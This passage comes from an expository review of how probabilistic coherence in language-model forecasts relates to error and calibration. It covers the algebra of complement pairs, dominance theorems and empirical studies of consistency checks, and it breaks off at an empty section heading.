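The details are harder to explain as sensible discounting, because a single level of trust in the speaker would shrink the effects of supporting and opposing sentences in the same proportion. For OLMo 2, a small open model, hearsay cut the effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 to 4.7 points but left the effect of opposing ones at about 26. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect of opposing sentences fell more, from 24.7 to 16.5 points. However, Jhang looked at this split only after seeing the results, and the models might find some remarks more believable than others.

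In the three models Jhang tested first, hearsay also increased the share of answers that moved the wrong way, for example from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo 2. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Random variation could explain part of the increase, because when the average movement is smaller, more movements are close enough to zero for noise to reverse them.

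A coherence test should therefore present evidence with the same status in every prompt. If the prompt for an event reports a fact and the prompt for its negation reports a rumour, the two probabilities need not sum to one. The stock-return experiments with irrelevant remarks were a fairer test because the same remark accompanied every question.

### When the procedure decides the result

The measuring procedure can change the result even when the evidence and the event stay the same. In the experiment that changed only the text before each answer, Kim and Kang also compared the models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. For each of the 20 combinations of model and question set, they computed both scores' expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The two errors differed by 0.304 on average when they read the token probability after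 a bare question. Reading it after the prompt that had produced the answer shifted that difference by 0.287. This change reversed which score looked better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations.

Rescaling can't explain all of this, because the new context changed the ranking of the answers. The chance that a correct answer had a higher token score than a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757, whereas pulling all the scores evenly towards 0.5 would have kept their order the same. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply made little difference.

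Small requests about format can matter as much. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang asked models for five estimates of the same probability, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights widened the gap between differently framed versions of a question by 3.88 percentage points. It did so by changing the estimates themselves. For the same five estimates, using the model's weights instead of an equal average changed the gap by less than 0.07 points.

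A format can even create something close to the pattern in the noise model. In the hearsay study, Jhang also compared a single estimate with the weighted average of five. For Qwen3-8B, the five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at or beyond 5% and 95% from 29.6% to 4.3%, and the average response to new facts from 18.6 to 10.7 points. If an even pull towards 0.5 caused all of the drop in response, d would be about 0.21. That would raise the total for a six-part partition from 1 to about 1.85, while every complement pair still summed to one. The pull was probably not even, because more answers also moved in the wrong direction. But a researcher using this format could find strong subadditivity that the same model would not show with single estimates.

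## What incoherence logically implies about error

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, and repeated and paraphrased prompts have ruled out noise and a faulty question. The two answers sum to 1.3 instead of 1, so they can't both be right. Some short algebra shows how much we can infer from this about the model's errors.

### Errors that add and errors that cancel

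Let P be the correct probability of the event and 1 − P that of its negation. "Correct" can mean the true chance, the probability that the evidence supports, or the outcome itself, coded 1 or 0. The argument needs only that the two correct values sum to one. If the model answers p and q, its errors are e₁ = p − P and e₂ = q − (1 − P). Adding them removes P:

e₁ + e₂ = p + q − 1.

The tester can compute the right-hand side without knowing P. If it isn't zero, at least one answer is wrong by at least half that amount. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its complement 0.6, at least one answer must be off by 0.15 or more. For larger sets of questions, the arbitrage profit is the minimum size of the largest error.

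If a model's probabilities for an event and its complement sum to exactly one, both may still be wrong, because the errors may be equal and opposite. A model that answers 0.9 for the event and 0.1 for its complement, when the correct probability of each is 0.5, has errors of +0.4 and −0.4 and passes the check.

It helps to split the errors into a shared part c and an opposed part m, so that e₁ = c + m and e₂ = c − m. Then c is half the deviation, and the total squared error is

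e₁² + e₂² = 2c² + 2m².

The complement check measures c but can't detect m. The two parts tend to have different causes. A lean towards "yes" raises both answers, so it adds to c. Overrating the evidence for the event raises p and lowers q, so it adds to m. A model that badly misjudges an election, but does so consistently across both questions, has a large m and a c of zero.

The answers 0.7 and 0.6 are compatible with very different amounts of error:

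| Correct probability of the event | Error on the event | Error on the negation | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.10 | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0.450 |

The deviation sets a lower bound on the error, here 0.045, but is little guide to how far above that bound the error is. Experiments would have to test whether models with large deviations also tend to have large hidden errors.

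### A correction that helps whatever happens

The coherent pair nearest to 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.55 and 0.45, which subtracts c from both answers. This lowers the total squared error by the same amount in either outcome:

| Outcome | Error of 0.7 and 0.6 | Error of 0.55 and 0.45 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.450 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.045 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.650 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.045 |

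The correction removes c and leaves m unchanged, so the total always falls by 2c², which is (p + q − 1)²/2. The Brier score averages over the two answers, so it falls by half as much. This guaranteed gain is often tiny because the deviation is squared. If a pair's sum misses 1 by 0.064, the average for Jev, the Brier score falls by 0.001. If it misses by 0.293, the average for Qwen's token probabilities, the score falls by 0.021.

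The same is true of any finite set of questions. One forecast strongly dominates another if it gets a lower penalty in every possible outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that every incoherent forecast is strongly dominated by a coherent one. No forecast strongly dominates a coherent one, since any different forecast gets a higher penalty in at least one outcome.

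They illustrate this with two events, E and F, where E can't happen unless F does. E could be rain tomorrow morning and F rain at any time tomorrow. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, and the nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both.

| Outcome | Error of 0.95 and 0.55 | Error of 0.75 and 0.75 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
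| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

This time the reduction depends on the outcome. It is largest when only F happens, because that is where a forecast with E far above F has the largest error. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate the theorem in a form that covers both examples: the reduction is always at least as large as the measured incoherence. For squared error, the measured incoherence is the sum of the squared changes to the answers, here 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

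### What the guarantee requires

The theorem applies to proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating their real probability. The Brier score is proper, but absolute error isn't. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6. That person expects an absolute error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 and only 0.47 from saying 0.65. The guarantee also fails for the pair above under absolute error. The answers 0.7 and 0.6 have a total error of 0.9 if the event happens and 1.1 if it doesn't. The coherent answers 0.55 and 0.45 have the same totals, and no coherent pair does better in both cases.

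The rule must also be continuous, meaning that a slight change in an answer never makes the penalty jump. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for rules with jumps. If a rule is continuous but the honest answer only ties for the lowest expected penalty, a weaker result holds, namely that some coherent forecast never does worse than the incoherent one.

The proof covers a finite number of events, although the set of possible outcomes may be infinite. The restriction to finitely many events doesn't limit testers, who can only ask a model finitely many questions. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) considers infinite lists of forecasts.

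Different proper scoring rules can lead to different corrections. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score, the best correction of 0.7 and 0.6 is about 0.555 and 0.445. The trader stops at these same prices in the logarithmic market that Paleka and colleagues use to measure incoherence, and the trader's guaranteed profit equals the guaranteed improvement in the score, 0.095.

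### A better pair with a worse answer in it

The guarantee applies to the total penalty, not to each answer. If the true chance of the event is 0.7, the model's answer to the positive question was exactly right and all the error was in the negation, so the correction makes the right answer less accurate.

| Question | True chance | Answer before | Expected squared error | Answer after | Expected squared error |
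|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.55 | 0.2325 |
| Its negation | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.3000 | 0.45 | 0.2325 |
| Total | | | 0.5100 | | 0.4650 |

The total falls by 0.045, as promised, but someone who uses only the answer to the positive question is worse off.

In this case it would be better to leave the 0.7 alone and change the 0.6 to 0.3, for an expected total of 0.42. The theorem doesn't cover this change, because 0.7 and 0.3 do worse than the original pair if the event doesn't happen (0.98 against 0.65). Every coherent pair that is guaranteed to improve on 0.7 and 0.6 gives the event a probability between about 0.526 and 0.570, so requiring a guarantee rules out the right answer of 0.7.

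In *An "Evidentialist" Worry about Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Easwaran and Fitelson (2012) use this to object to the claim that dominance explains why people ought to be coherent. A person's evidence may require one of their current probabilities, while every forecast that dominates theirs changes it. So the fact that some coherent forecast is sure to beat yours is a poor reason to adopt that particular forecast. The objection doesn't dispute the mathematics, or show that evidence and coherence conflict in this example, since 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy both.

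A tester who knows which wording is more reliable can give errors on that question more weight. Predd and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when each event has its own scoring rule, which allows for such weights. If errors on the positive question count three times as much, the nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.6 becomes 0.625 and 0.375, and the weighted total falls by 0.0675 in either outcome. Each choice of weights guarantees a lower total under those weights, but the tester can't tell from the model's two answers which weights to choose.

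### When incoherence is itself a calibration error

The design of the questions sometimes makes it possible to prove miscalibration without knowing which statements are true. Exactly one third of the single-label statements that Li and colleagues tested were true, but Jev's answers to them averaged 0.380. A calibrated forecaster's average answer must equal the overall share of true statements, because the two are equal within each group of statements given the same probability. Jev's average was 0.047 too high, so it was miscalibrated on these statements.

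Li and colleagues call this an error of calibration in the large, meaning a gap between the average probability and the overall frequency. The miscalibration term in the Brier score is an average of squared gaps, so it can't be less than the square of the average gap, which here is 0.047², or about 0.002.

The inference works because the questions cover a whole partition, which fixes in advance how many of the statements are true. In a set of complement pairs, half the statements are true, so calibrated answers must average 0.5. Jev's mean signed deviation of +0.054 means its answers average 0.527. A tester who asks only the positive questions doesn't know how many should come true, so they can't draw this conclusion.

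The result applies only to the questions that were averaged. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration depends on the question set as well as the forecaster, so a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly miscalibrated on one topic within it. A calibration report on the multiple-choice version of the same items would also not show Jev's excess, because Jev's probabilities always sum to one in that format.

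Incoherence implies miscalibration only if the sums of complement pairs differ from 1 on average. If one pair sums to 1.2 and another to 0.8, the four answers still average 0.5, and nothing follows about calibration. Much of the incoherence in Qwen's written numbers consisted of deviations that cancelled out in this way.

### Coherent but useless, calibrated but incoherent

A model that answers 0.5 for every event and its negation, or one third for each of three labels, is coherent but uninformative. Its answers are also calibrated over the full set of statements, since half of the statements about events and their negations are true, as are a third of the statements about labels.

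Coherence doesn't rule out dogmatism either. In a published comment on a paper about calibration, Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. These beliefs are coherent. If rain falls on half of all days, regardless of the date, this person will have a Brier score of about 0.5, twice as bad as answering 0.5 every time.

Calibrated forecasters can also be incoherent in less contrived ways, such as by using different evidence for an event and its complement. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a barometer and a satellite picture each indicate the next day's weather correctly 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. A model uses only the barometer when asked whether it will rain, and only the satellite picture when asked whether it will stay dry. It answers 0.7 if the instrument indicates "yes" and 0.3 if it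 indicates "no". Its answers to each question are calibrated, but on days when the instruments disagree about the weather, the two probabilities sum to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1.

All its answers are calibrated, because 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 come true, as do 30% of those it rates at 0.3. But the instruments disagree on 42% of days, and on those days its two answers sum to 1.4 or 0.6. Correcting them to sum to 1 makes both answers 0.5.

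| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when the instruments agree | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Answers when they disagree | 0.7 and 0.7, or 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.193 |

The Brier score improves, but calibration gets worse because the model now assigns 0.7 only when both instruments indicate the same weather, and on those days they are right 84% of the time. The incoherence came from leaving out evidence, and removing the incoherence made the answers more informative but too cautious. The dominance theorem therefore guarantees a better score but not better calibration, and a perfectly calibrated model can become miscalibrated when it is made coherent.

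### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A famous theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) nevertheless connects the two properties. Dawid considers a weather forecaster who each day states the probability of rain the next day, then learns whether it rained. The forecaster derives every forecast from a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, updating it as results come in. Someone then selects days for a test by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as choosing every day with a forecast close to 0.3.

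Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain of passing. According to the forecaster's own distribution, the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days shrinks to zero with probability one as the number of selected days grows without limit. This is because the forecaster, given everything known so far, expects the next outcome to equal the forecast on average. Errors therefore do not tend to build up in one direction, and they average out over a long enough run.

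This theorem is about what coherent forecasters believe, and it doesn't constrain the actual weather. Kadane's forecaster, who believes it rains on odd-numbered days, is also certain of being calibrated. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) proved that no coherent forecaster is calibrated in every possible world. For any such forecaster, we can describe a world where the chance of rain is 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, 0.3 whenever the forecast is 0.7, and similarly mismatched for every other forecast.

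Dawid thought the theorem counted against coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know that they might be, but a coherent one has to give this possibility a probability of zero. That conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that could really happen. Coherence also rules out a natural way of learning from mistakes. If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, it seems sensible to replace the next 30% with 20%. But the forecaster already knew that record when arriving at the new 30%, so replacing it is incoherent.

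Dawid's response was to treat one's own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical system's, and to revise or replace them when they don't match the recorded outcomes, even though this is incoherent. He remarked that the dilemma is harmless for an actual system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because nobody assumed it was infallible. The same applies to a language model, whose users can recalibrate its answers without contradicting their own beliefs.

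Kadane didn't find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable, because it concerns the infinitely long run and no finite record can refute it. A forecaster with a complete distribution has also already decided how to respond to every possible record, so a bad record gives no new reason to respond differently. Kadane conceded that no human could write down such a distribution.

Teddy Seidenfeld instead concluded in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor standard for judging forecasters. If every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, that certainty gives no reason to prefer one to another. In the short run, scoring forecasters on calibration encourages them to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster has said 0.9 on nine days and it rained on all nine. On the tenth day, the forecaster thinks rain has only a 10% chance. Saying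 0.9 again will probably produce a perfectly calibrated record, with rain on nine of the ten days. The Brier score discourages this, since the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.73 for saying 0.9 and 0.09 for saying 0.1.

Seidenfeld also warned that a calibration curve means little unless one considers how the questions are connected. This matters for language models because they usually answer test questions without learning any of the outcomes, whereas Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, without this feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if the events also seem independent.

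Coherent forecasts can look miscalibrated when the outcomes depend on one shared uncertainty. Suppose you know that a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but not which side. Before any of the next hundred tosses, you should give heads a probability of 0.5 on each. These answers are coherent and fit your evidence, but they will almost certainly look miscalibrated, because heads will come up about 80 times or about 20. The same can happen with forecasts about companies. Suppose a model coherently gives each of fifty firms a 30% chance of cutting jobs next year. The share that do so may be far higher than 30% if a recession begins, and far lower if it doesn't.

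## Does incoherence track error in practice?

A contradiction proves that a model has made some error, but only experiments can show whether visible contradictions usually come with large hidden errors. Researchers have tested three separate claims about this:

- Models that contradict themselves less are more accurate than other models.
- A single model is less accurate on the questions where it contradicts itself.
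- Incoherence goes with miscalibration in particular, and not only with a worse overall score.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Suppose three models' probabilities for an event and its complement miss a total of 1 by 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 on average, and their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.19 and 0.22. The more coherent models are more accurate. But each model's contradictions may fall on easy and hard questions alike, in which case a user who notices a contradiction has no reason to distrust the answers involved more than the model's other answers. All three models may also be equally well calibrated, with the more accurate ones separating likely events from unlikely ones more sharply.

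### Ten consistency checks and the Brier score

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy across forecasters. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended and had resolved by late August 2024. GPT-4o turned them into groups of questions, each group linked by one of ten logical relations. Each relation had 200 groups from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news, and another model call rejected groups that didn't fit.

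Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's Brier score with its average inconsistency. The forecasters were eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. One measure of inconsistency was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a logarithmic market. The other compared each violation with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by counting simulated outcomes.

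The table gives the correlations, with the market measure first in each cell. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores. The second column shows whether a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question would pass the check.

| Relation | Always answering 0.5 | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to one | Passes | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
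| Paraphrases get equal answers | Passes | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| An event is no likelier than its consequence | Passes | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| "A and B" lies within its logical limits | Passes | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| "A or B" lies within its logical limits | Passes | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | Passes | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| Law of total probability | Passes | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
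| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | Fails | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | Fails | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| The same rule for three events | Fails | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The combined scores support the claim that more consistent forecasters are more accurate, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85. Results for individual checks vary widely: the correlation reached 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities, but for the complement check it was 0.67 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. With so few forecasters, the negative figure may be due to chance, but it doesn't support using complement pairs alone to measure accuracy.

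The column for 0.5 suggests why some checks track error better than others. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks. This forecaster passes seven of the ten checks overall. It fails the two conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5, and the check that adds "B but not A". The correlations average 0.70 for these three checks and 0.28 for the other seven.

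A weak forecaster can therefore improve its score on the seven easier checks by hedging, even if this makes its answers less accurate. The conditional checks penalize uninformative answers, which may be why they track accuracy better. This explanation comes after the fact, and it doesn't fit the result for the check on "A and B", which has an average correlation of 0.66 even though always answering 0.5 passes it.

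Paleka and colleagues excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B in its basic setup, because including them would have given their hypothesis an unfair advantage. They also point out that the Brier score depends partly on when a model's training data end. A strong model with older data can score worse than a weaker one with newer data, which would obscure any link between Brier score and consistency.

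Other evidence on paraphrases is weaker still. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between models' consistency across paraphrases and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly.

### Fifteen models on the same stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar more recently found a closer relationship. They ranked their 15 models by arbitrage profit on the stock-return questions and by Brier score. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

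The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Average profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. If coherence tracks accuracy, a coherence test could rank models with much less data than an accuracy test needs.

The design made it hard for a model to look coherent by hedging. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions about a stock would give the four ranges of returns a total probability of 2. A bettor could make a profit of 0.25 from these answers, more than the average profit from any of the 15 models. The hedging model would also have a worse Brier score, 0.25, than any of the 15.

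Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the same answers determine both scores. In a typical set from Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, at least one answer was about 0.2 away from any coherent set. Correcting such a set would always lower its total squared error by at least 0.2², or 0.04, which is about 0.003 for each of the 14 answers. The best and worst Brier scores differ by only 0.019, so incoherence alone could explain at least 15% of a gap that size. It would explain more if several of the 14 answers were far off, as seems likely.

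Memorization may also have contributed. Some of the models' training data extended beyond the dates of the returns, which Andrews and Sarkar warn could have improved accuracy. A model that remembered a return would also give coherent answers about it. The effect was probably small, because a model that had memorized most of the returns would have a Brier score near zero, and no model did.

### General ability as a common cause

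The simplest explanation for these correlations is that more capable models are both more accurate and more coherent. They know more about the world, which improves accuracy, and they misread fewer questions and make fewer arithmetic errors, which improves coherence. If so, coherence would predict accuracy without contributing much to it.

Research on belief updating supports part of this explanation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely models follow Bayes' theorem when they update their probabilities on new evidence in a prompt. Larger and more capable models followed it more closely.

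Paleka and colleagues checked how well general ability predicted accuracy in their own data, measuring ability by the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These error rates correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from the news. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with it, at no less than 0.62 and 0.49 respectively.

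If general ability, as MMLU measures it, were the only link between inconsistency and inaccuracy, their correlation would equal the correlation between MMLU errors and inconsistency multiplied by the correlation between MMLU errors and the Brier score. No correlation can exceed 1, so on these figures the product could be at most 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news. The observed correlations are higher, so the consistency checks seem to measure something that MMLU doesn't.

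That may still be a form of general ability, since an exam of factual knowledge only roughly measures how well a model reasons about uncertain events. The smallest difference, between 0.62 and 0.55, could also be due to chance.

Coherence can still help in choosing between models even if it correlates with accuracy only because both depend on ability. But a correlation found among models that weren't trained for coherence may not hold once someone changes a model's coherence without changing its ability, for example by training it on the checks themselves.

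In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked human forecasters for extra probabilities about related events. They used these to adjust each person's forecasts and to give more coherent people more weight in the group average. In two studies, this improved on a simple average by up to 30%. That figure combines the effects of adjusting and weighting, so it does not show how much more accurate the coherent people were to begin with. Coherent people may also simply have known more about the subject.

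### Rival answers to the same question

A user deciding which of a model's answers to trust needs evidence from within that model. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tests whether a model's confidence in rival answers shows when its chosen answer is wrong.

They suspected that models are suggestible, meaning that a model gives a claim a higher probability merely because the claim appears in the prompt. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990, though at most one of these can be true. A model that has learned his birth year should be less affected by which year the prompt mentions.

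One test used 1,000 trivia questions. The model Qwen3-8B generated ten answers to each and was then asked separately whether each answer was correct. Its confidence in each answer was calculated from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", and these confidences were added up for each question. The mean and median totals were both higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. For many wrong answers, however, the total was close to zero, which suggests that the model's confidence reflected its lack of knowledge.

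The result could have been different. If a model had consistently given low probabilities when it didn't know the answer, its totals would have been *lower* on the questions it got wrong. If most of its errors had been firm misconceptions, the totals would have been about the same for right and wrong answers.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin corrected the model's confidence in its chosen answer by dividing it by the total confidence for all the answers, or by 1 if the total was below 1. Here are two invented questions that a model answers with the same confidence.

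| | Confidence in the chosen answer | Confidence in two rivals | Total | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Question 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 and 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.45 |

The rivals also have to be real alternatives. If the model generates both "Quito" and "the city of Quito", counting both would inflate the total. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore gave less weight to duplicates and to answers compatible with the chosen one. They used another model to detect whether one statement implies or contradicts another.

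The next table shows the effect of this correction on six models. The four smaller models answered questions from TriviaQA, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered harder questions from SimpleQA. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking score |
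|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 → 0.171 | 0.242 → 0.190 | 0.817 → 0.853 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 → 0.084 | 0.383 → 0.164 | 0.720 → 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 → 0.168 | 0.208 → 0.192 | 0.826 → 0.845 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 → 0.218 | 0.299 → 0.236 | 0.702 → 0.791 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 → 0.164 | 0.549 → 0.222 | 0.644 → 0.729 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 → 0.105 | 0.393 → 0.199 | 0.617 → 0.662 |

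The large falls in calibration error are weaker evidence than they look. These models were overconfident, and the correction divides by a number that is never below 1, so it can only lower confidence. Lowering confidence in every answer by the same proportion would also have reduced calibration error, even if incoherence were unrelated to which answers were wrong.

The ranking scores are more informative, because lowering confidence equally in every answer would not change their ranking. These scores rose for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.09, so the correction must have lowered confidence in wrong answers relative to right ones. This is good evidence that incoherence helps to identify a model's errors, but the effect is modest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a wrong answer still had higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

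The benefit disappeared when Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the weights for duplicate and compatible answers. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error rose to 0.358 and the ranking score fell to 0.778, both worse than with no correction. A coherence check that uses a faulty partition can therefore be worse than no check.

Asking about each answer separately also helps. In an older method, the model lists its best guesses and their probabilities in a single reply, where it can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up. This method had a lower ranking score than the corrected separate answers for all six models, for example 0.604 against 0.853 for Qwen3-8B. Part of the difference may arise because the single-reply method used written numbers instead of token probabilities.

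Wang and Stengel-Eskin's full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of repeated replies that give the same answer. This raised the ranking score further for every model, to 0.879 for Qwen3-8B, and lowered calibration error for all but Qwen3-1.7B. Repeated sampling alone did not match it for Qwen3-8B, even with 100 replies per question. Whether a model accepts rival answers thus seems to provide information beyond the variation in its own answers.

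All these tests concern facts that someone could look up. A model that accepts several birth years for an actor is missing a fact, whereas a forecaster can reasonably be unsure how an election will turn out. Incoherence may be a less useful warning sign for forecasts, where even a well-informed model is often wrong.

### Errors that a model repeats consistently

Incoherence can't reveal a mistake that a model repeats every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives examples from trivia questions put to a DeepSeek model and to Anthropic's Sonnet. After each answer, the researchers generated three more and counted how many agreed with the original. All three agreed for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. These errors included claims about a boxer and the origin of ambulances.

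These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. But they illustrate the error that, according to the earlier algebra, a coherence test can't detect, where a model overrates an event and underrates its negation by the same amount. A model that assigns a very high probability to a false claim about a boxer is likely to assign very low probabilities to the alternatives, so its answers will sum to about one.

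Agreement among the repeats was also the weakest signal in the comparison, with ranking scores of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. The models' stated confidence scored higher, at 0.920 and 0.959.

### Does incoherence go with miscalibration?

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so its correlations with incoherence do not show whether incoherence tracks calibration. Matta and colleagues examined calibration directly and concluded that it is largely separate from coherence.

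The researchers compared three measures of a Qwen reasoning model's confidence: the number it wrote, the probability it assigned to the token "True", and the share of 16 replies that gave the same answer. They checked whether the probabilities of the different answers to a question summed to one. They also used two-step questions, such as "What currency does the country where this singer was born use?" The probability of answering this question correctly should equal the probability of getting the country right times the probability of getting the currency right given the correct country.

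| | Written number | Token probability | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from a sum of one | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average deviation on two-step questions | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Ranking score | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The written probabilities deviated least from the product rule on the two-step questions but were the worst calibrated. Almost all of them were close to 1, so the product rule held (1 × 1 = 1) even when the answers were wrong. A model that always assigns probability 1 can pass this check, just as a model that always assigns 0.5 can pass a complement check.

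The same certainty produced enormous errors in the sums. The written probabilities missed a total of one by about five on average, as they would if the model were certain of six different answers to the same question. At most one of those answers could be right, so the model had to be overconfident. As the algebra of partitions implies, a check that adds up rival answers can detect overconfidence, whereas a check that multiplies probabilities can miss it entirely. (The shares of replies always sum to one, so their perfect score shows nothing about the model.)

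The two-step checks may also flag factual errors as incoherence. Suppose a model wrongly identifies the singer's birthplace as Japan and answers "yen" with 0.95 confidence. When told that the country is Laos, it answers "kip" with only 0.60 confidence. These answers are coherent, because the model has more information about Japan's currency than about Laos's.

Matta and colleagues, however, expect confidence to be at least as high once the model knows the country, since that question is easier. When they measured confidence by shares of replies, it was lower in 31% of cases. Their reasoning is valid if the model would give the same final answer both times, but not if the answers differ, as with "yen" and "kip". Some of the 31% may be cases in which a coherent model got the first step wrong, which would make incoherence seem more closely related to error than it is.

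### Changing one without the other

If incoherence and miscalibration had the same cause, reducing one should usually reduce the other. Matta and colleagues report in their abstract that common ways of lowering calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed.

Telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also lowered the deviation on two-step questions by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144. But the average difference in confidence between paraphrases of a question barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model combine probabilities without making it less sensitive to wording.

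Training on human feedback had a different effect, improving calibration but making the model less coherent and its confidence scores less useful. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version given additional training of this kind. Nemotron's calibration error was lower, at 0.325 instead of 0.365, but its deviation on two-step questions was 15% larger. Its ranking score fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

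Incoherence and calibration error did not rise together with model size either. Across four Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the difference between paraphrases rose steadily with size, from 0.252 to 0.625. Calibration error did not, with values of 0.400, 0.364, 0.271 and 0.365 from smallest to largest. The smaller models may only appear more coherent. If a small model gives a different answer nearly every time, the share of replies that agree is low under every wording, which leaves less room for a difference between paraphrases.

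These comparisons used no more than 200 questions per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. They show that calibration and coherence can change separately, but not how often this happens.

### Robustness to rewording

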